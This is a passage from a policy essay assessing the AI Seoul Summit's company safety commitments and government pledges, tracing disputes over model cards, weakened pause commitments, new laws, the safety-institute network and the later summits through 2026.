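### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation of a broken pledge concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card, where developers usually report safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a breach of the Seoul pledge. Google's head of product for Gemini had told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would come with the full launch. But TIME noted that Google had opened the model to all its free users days before she said this.

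Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, and included little on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results, which mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 British lawmakers to the head of Google DeepMind. It now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers. Google DeepMind said that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was among those that had checked its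 models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Whether Google broke its commitments depends on the clause. The companies promised to report their models' capabilities publicly but set no deadline, so a late model card is not clearly a breach. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google said it had tested the model internally. The same paragraph asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* therefore alleges a breach of the paragraph's "spirit".

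The case under paragraph VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments took part in its risk assessments, but it gave no explanation for five months and did not answer Fortune's direct questions in April. In August, when the letter was about to appear, Google told TIME the names of three outside testers and said that the British institute had received the model only after its release. This answer weakened Google's defence, because a check made after release cannot inform the decision to release.

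Some people who follow AI safety closely thought the letter had picked the wrong target, because other companies disclosed less. There is some evidence for this. By late August, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, according to Nolan. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model", an argument the Seoul definition allows. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

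The episode partly supports the newsletter reader's claim about reputation. Public pressure got Google to answer, but too late to help anyone deciding in March whether to trust the model.

### The retreat from promises to stop

The most demanding promise made in Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks could not be controlled, and it is the one companies have kept least well.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its responsible scaling policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In a public post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Anthropic also said that no company could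 put some of the strongest security measures in place alone, and that American politics had turned against regulation. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, describe another part of Anthropic's reasoning, that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. They disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The earlier policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. Anthropic had widened that clause in the second version, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to October 2024, five months after Seoul. Williams and Freund also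 valued what Anthropic added, above all a risk report every three to six months that covers some models used only inside the company. They worried most that other companies would weaken their own commitments in the same way without adopting the additions.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now saw no value in any company's safety promises.

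Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do when their approaches changed. The new policy is much harder to reconcile with the promise to stop in paragraph IV, because Anthropic can now report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed. A possible defence is that the clause letting approaches "evolve" refers to all eight paragraphs, including paragraph IV. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed the policy among the ways it was meeting or working towards the Seoul commitments.

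The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made theirs depend on what competitors did. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

The same reviewers credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and models used internally, and Meta with adding detail on how it identifies risks. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, the grade for Anthropic's framework had risen from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-, while Google DeepMind's had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D+ to D. Anthropic's grade rose only months after it gave up its pause commitment, which suggests that a framework can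 become more thorough even as its central promise weakens.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute is Max Tegmark's and that several of its reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which Anthropic's announcement confirms in Anthropic's case.

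### From pledge to legal duty

Two sets of rules now cover much of what the companies promised. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels.

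Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it signed the code and so must supply one to the regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on the code from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. In December 2024, Chinese industry made voluntary commitments similar to those made in Seoul, but none of these three companies had published a full safety framework by mid-2026.

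The duties are narrower than the pledges in one important respect, because SB 53 makes a company describe the thresholds it uses but lets the company choose them. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its responsible scaling policy remains voluntary. Anthropic could therefore drop the pause from the policy without changing the framework.

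The newsletter reader was right that voluntary measures would lead to law. Anthropic says that policies like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code, and Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for them. This counts against Cantwell-Corn's view that self-regulation is a way to put off binding rules, at least in California, New York and the EU. That view fits Britain better. Peter Kyle, later technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation. Davies's warning has also proved correct, since the new laws adopt a format that companies devised and let them decide much of the content.

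Events in 2026 also supported Moles's point about leverage. Anthropic at first restricted its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, to selected organisations. This was close to the public example of braking he had asked for. But in June the company publicly released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security. The department used export-control powers, which do not depend on any company's promise.

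## Seoul's place in the summit series, from Paris to 2026

The governments at Seoul also made two promises specific enough to follow up. They intended to link their AI safety institutes in a network and to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit.

### The network of safety institutes

In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety. This drew some of the warmest praise of May 2024. Allen and Adamson of CSIS noted that Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes to join the American and British ones, and that the EU expected its AI Office to do the same job. They thought governments' capacity for AI safety work would soon "increase dramatically". They also thought Bletchley had established the idea of a safety institute and Seoul had turned it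 into an international effort. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, also credited Seoul with giving the idea momentum.

A week after the summit, Ima Bello wrote that she thought it had been a success. The Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* reprinted her verdict alongside a less favorable comment from her colleague Mark Brakel, who had told Euronews that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". Brakel was talking about the company pledges, so the two did not necessarily disagree. Bello later co-wrote a policy memo that makes a fuller case. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) judged the first two summits successful because they filled a gap left by the OECD, the G7 and the UN, met regularly without formal structure, and pushed governments and companies to act. It counted the national institutes among the results.

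Alex Hern objected in the Guardian that the institutes could only observe and report, and might end up watching harm accumulate. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that publicity was a form of power. An institute could test models already on the market and publish any awkward findings, and companies would respond because none wanted to come last. His argument depends on the institutes publishing what they find, but in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public learned of the British institute's involvement from Google, five months after the model's release.

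The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists its founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but did not join separately, perhaps because the Commission represented them. Kenya joined although it had signed only the ministers' text. China was not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned that it might feel excluded and participate less if the summits relied too heavily on the network.

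The members cited the Seoul text as their starting point and chose to work on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and help for countries with less expertise. They described themselves as technical organisations. Their mission statement gave them no say over whether a company could release a model, so Hern's objection applied to the network as much as to its members.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became the network's coordinator through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". The network's stated aims also changed. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments and society understand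 the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is about measuring capabilities and building the public trust on which adoption of AI depends. It uses the word "safety" only in the old name and never uses "risk".

Since then, the network's work has been technical and rather modest. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had agreed by early 2026 that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. Governments had founded the network to advance the science of safety, but its members had not settled the large question of whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories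 of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm.

In July 2026 the network returned to Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results from different laboratories comparable, and drawing out a model's full capability so that tests do not underestimate it. The guide partly fulfils the plan ministers made in Seoul 26 months earlier to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines". Severe risk also remained a topic. Canada's institute published a companion piece on what evaluators should disclose, and one of its concerns was that details of chemical, biological and nuclear tests could help someone misuse a model.

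All ten founding members were still in the network then, including the United States, whose new administration had shown little interest in AI safety. The duller name may have helped keep them together, though none has said so.

### The missing thresholds

In the Ministerial Statement, governments planned to work on the thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to define the capabilities that could create severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

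Public accounts made the ministers' plan sound firmer than it was. The British government's closing press release announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly went further with the headline *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. A red line is usually a limit that nobody may cross, but the ministers had not promised one or said what they would do if a model reached a threshold. Even so, outsiders took the plan seriously. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper proposing new international institutions, treated defining thresholds and the right response to each as a key next step for the summit series.

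There is no public sign that governments produced the proposals. The network's mission statement, issued six months after Seoul, does not mention thresholds. In January 2025, after a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, Velasco and colleagues listed the achievements of the series and did not include thresholds. Officials may have exchanged drafts privately, but governments published nothing comparable to the companies' frameworks before the Paris summit.

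Changes of government may partly explain this. Michelle Donelan had said that Britain would "continue to play the leading role" in these discussions, but her party lost power that July. Henry de Zoete, the UK's co-lead negotiator for Seoul, stopped advising the prime minister the same month, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. France, the next host, had other priorities.

The lapse also left people outside the industry without an agreed standard for judging the thresholds that companies chose for themselves. The summit had set companies and governments the same deadline for saying where severe risk begins, and only companies met it, and only partly.

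### Paris

Allen and Adamson of CSIS had predicted the change of priorities in May 2024. French officials told them that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris summit. The two also noted that President Emmanuel Macron had recently named talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance as the areas of an AI "battle", and guessed that safety might become a subset of governance.

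The count was right, but the guess was slightly too pessimistic. The French organisers set up five workstreams, on AI as a public good, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". Safety stayed on the agenda, but it shared a workstream with trust and security.

Safety was less prominent in the Paris declaration than it had been in Seoul, where ministers named specific dangerous capabilities. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists the declaration's priorities as wider access to AI, avoiding concentrated markets, international cooperation, sustainability, good effects on jobs, and AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". "Safe" is the fifth of the seven adjectives in the last priority.

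Sixty-one countries, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, so a stronger safety text would hardly have won him over. Downing Street said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Damian Collins, a former British technology minister, doubted this explanation in *What happened at the AI summit in Paris*. He thought the refusal looked like an attempt to show sympathy for the Trump administration's deregulation, and feared that Britain would find itself adrift.

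The United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but only the United States signed in Seoul and only China signed in Paris. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes China as refraining from signing the Seoul Declaration, but that was the leaders' text, and the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China could have signed the Ministerial Statement, which contained the promise on thresholds, but did not.

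The Paris summit disappointed people who worried about severe risks from AI. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published two critical commentaries. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* complained that the meeting had "pivoted to boosterism" instead of facing the possibility of AI as capable as people. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called Paris a successful fundraiser and contrasted it with Bletchley and Seoul, which it credited with "a tight focus on safety". In May 2024, however, critics had accused Seoul's hosts of diluting the focus on safety, so Seoul's reputation as a safety summit owes a good deal to what followed it.

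In *Paris AI Action Summit*, Gérald Santucci criticised the major countries for failing to acknowledge the legacy of the first two summits. If he is right, the lapse of the threshold promise was part of a wider break with those summits.

Others thought the break was overdue. An article published by eTrade for all, an initiative on digital trade and development, welcomed "the end of Bletchley's AI risk focus" and called Paris a success that brought clarity to the global debate. It conceded that the Paris declaration was more modest than the ambitious ones from Bletchley and Seoul. Both camps largely agreed that the change came at the Paris summit.

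### New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, increased the scale of the series. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 endorsements within days of the summit's close, more than three times the number for the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Korean civil society groups had complained of "an elite club" in 2024, but they could no longer make that complaint about the list of signatories.

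Some who had praised the earlier meetings saw drawbacks in the series' growth. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) revisited the 2025 memo that July and found that the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They wanted a separate track for frontier AI, with technical meetings between summits, so that wider participation would not come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance".

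This recommendation reflects rather well on Seoul's format. Under the 2025 memo's proposal, interim meetings of ministers and experts would track earlier commitments and prepare the next main summit. The organisers had given a similar job to the Korean "mini summit", which critics had treated as a sign of decline.

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI's opportunities for prosperity and promoting its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". This pairing is closer to Seoul's goals than to Bletchley's or to the five workstreams in Paris. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028. This doesn't show that Swiss officials took Seoul as a model, but the 2024 hosts' argument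 that safety and innovation belong together is now common in the series.

### Two readings of Seoul

That continuity can also be a reason to criticize Seoul. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of the language of leading AI executives, argues that the summit "subtly foreshadowed" a new consensus by adding innovation to the agenda, and that Paris then solidified it. On this reading, Seoul began the move away from catastrophic risk. The evidence is mainly the stated goals and the order of events, ending with Vance's speech. Still, no host since Bletchley has made safety the only subject.

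But the sequence does not show that Seoul caused the later change. French officials were already describing a five-topic summit to CSIS around the time of the Seoul meeting, so they can't have waited to see how its broader agenda went. The American position changed eight months after Seoul, when a new administration took office. It is fair to say that Seoul "foreshadowed" the change, which is a weaker claim than saying Seoul "began" it.

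Velasco and colleagues also thought that Seoul and Paris had widened the summit agenda in different ways. They classed Seoul as a meeting on advanced AI that added the technology's opportunities to the agenda, and Paris as one that added subjects with no particular connection to advanced AI, such as culture and general misinformation. They thought the first approach could keep a clear focus, but feared that the second would draw the series into wider social disputes.

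A competing view is that the series obtained its most specific safety promises in Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* calls the company commitments the summit's most significant result. Velasco and colleagues used them as their main example of one summit building on another, because governments in Seoul secured the promise of frameworks for Paris. They also noted that the European code of practice had built on commitments from the series. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, names four voluntary outcomes of the first three summits, two of them from Seoul: the Ministerial Statement and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *From Bletchley to Geneva*, the programme of the finance and technology conference Point Zero Forum, describes Seoul as a "deepening of the safety agenda" and Paris as the pivot.

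This reading relies on the texts, where it has the better evidence. No government document from Paris that these writers cite is as precise about dangerous capabilities as paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of the Ministerial Statement. But some of its supporters were judging their own work. De Zoete, who had negotiated for Britain at Seoul, was a main co-author of the 2025 memo, and Yoshua Bengio, whose scientific report the memo counts as an achievement, was another of its 30 authors. They also wrote before the companies' deadline, so the success they described was that the promises had been made. The deadline for the governments' most specific promise, on thresholds, was then about a month away.
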